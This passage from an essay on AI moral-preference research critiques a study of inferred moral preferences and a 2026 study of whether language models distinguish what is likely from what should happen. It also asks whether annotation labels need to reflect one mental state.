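| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, choose a level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, choose a level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The results for dilemmas suggest that people can tell a model something about their moral preferences that 20 choices don't reveal. When people could keep or remove inferences about films, they clearly preferred the corrected summary, although the corrections hadn't made the model any better at predicting their choices. They may have preferred it because it repeated what they had just told the model, so endorsement needs a separate check.

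The participants were also comparing two models. Someone who prefers one summary may still think that both misdescribe her, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would accept the inferred preferences as their own. A researcher could test this by showing each participant her own summary and a stranger's, without saying which was which, and asking whether each was accurate. If people accepted strangers' summaries nearly as often as their own, their agreement would be little evidence that the summaries described them. Including a few inferences that contradict the person's choices would also help identify people who accept whatever the program suggests. That risk is particularly relevant in the group for which the program had already selected a level.

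Another problem is that the question about the dilemmas asked participants to choose the action that was "more ethical or understandable", though an action can be one without being the other. A father's theft of baby formula may be more understandable than letting the baby go hungry for a night but less ethical than asking a neighbour for help. A participant who chooses the theft could be excusing the father or approving of the theft. Her later confirmation that she values family over rules doesn't show which she meant.

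### Whether models separate "likely" from "should"

A model trained on labels that mix public opinion with moral judgment may have trouble separating the two in its answers. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested whether six models distinguish what is likely to happen from what should happen. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to generate 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario compares two people with identical qualifications but different demographics. The six models answered who was likely to do better and who should do better.

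In one case, two equally qualified technicians of different races compete for a single interview. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the white candidate when asked who is likely to get it, citing evidence of discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should get it. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in both answers.

Bhargava and colleagues scored models by how much more often they treated the two people equally when asked what *should* happen than when asked what was likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, and GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. But in 255 scenarios, only the "should" question included an instruction to select one person, so a model that treated both equally in answering it was disobeying the instruction. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5 scored 0.02. In a simplified version of the questions, removing a single word could change a model's average score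 by as much as 0.46.

GPT-5.5's score near zero doesn't prove that it confused the questions. A person who understood the difference would still give the same answer to both if she believed that employers mostly treat equal candidates equally. The high scores are more informative, because a model that treated the questions as equivalent would be unlikely to score high.

A clearer test would use cases where nobody disputes that the two answers differ. A model could estimate whether a stranger who finds $500 in an unmarked envelope will hand it in, and judge whether he should. The existing scenarios also concern fair treatment, so the scores don't measure how models handle dilemmas like the footbridge. In a separate test, models could estimate how many people would approve of the push and judge whether those people would be right.

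### Whether a label has to report one mental state

Labels can be useful even when a developer doesn't know exactly what they record. A company that wants to predict which posts will draw complaints can compare its labels with the complaints, without knowing whether its annotators felt offended, thought the posts were wrong or guessed how others would react. Similarly, Crone and colleagues' average ratings are reliable enough for psychologists to pick out images that most people find immoral, even though any single rating depends heavily on who gave it.

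This is a good defence when somebody can check the labels against the outcome they are meant to predict, but a label that works in one place can fail in another if the mixture of mental states behind it changes. Suppose half the annotators on a platform give their own view and half guess what others think. On the first platform, 60% of people object to a joke and 80% expect others to object. On the second, 80% object and 60% expect others to. The labels come out the same, because

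(60% + 80%)/2 = (80% + 60%)/2 = 70%

If complaints depend on who actually objects, the second platform will get a third more complaints than the first. A company that checked its labels only on the first platform would be unprepared for the increase.

The defence also requires an outcome the company can check predictions against, such as the number of complaints. Developers have no comparable outcome for checking which acts are wrong. If a developer wants a chatbot to give moral advice and tests it only against more labels of the same kind, a high score shows that the model predicts those labels, whatever they measure. The developer then has to decide whose judgment the advice should follow and ask those people directly for their judgment.
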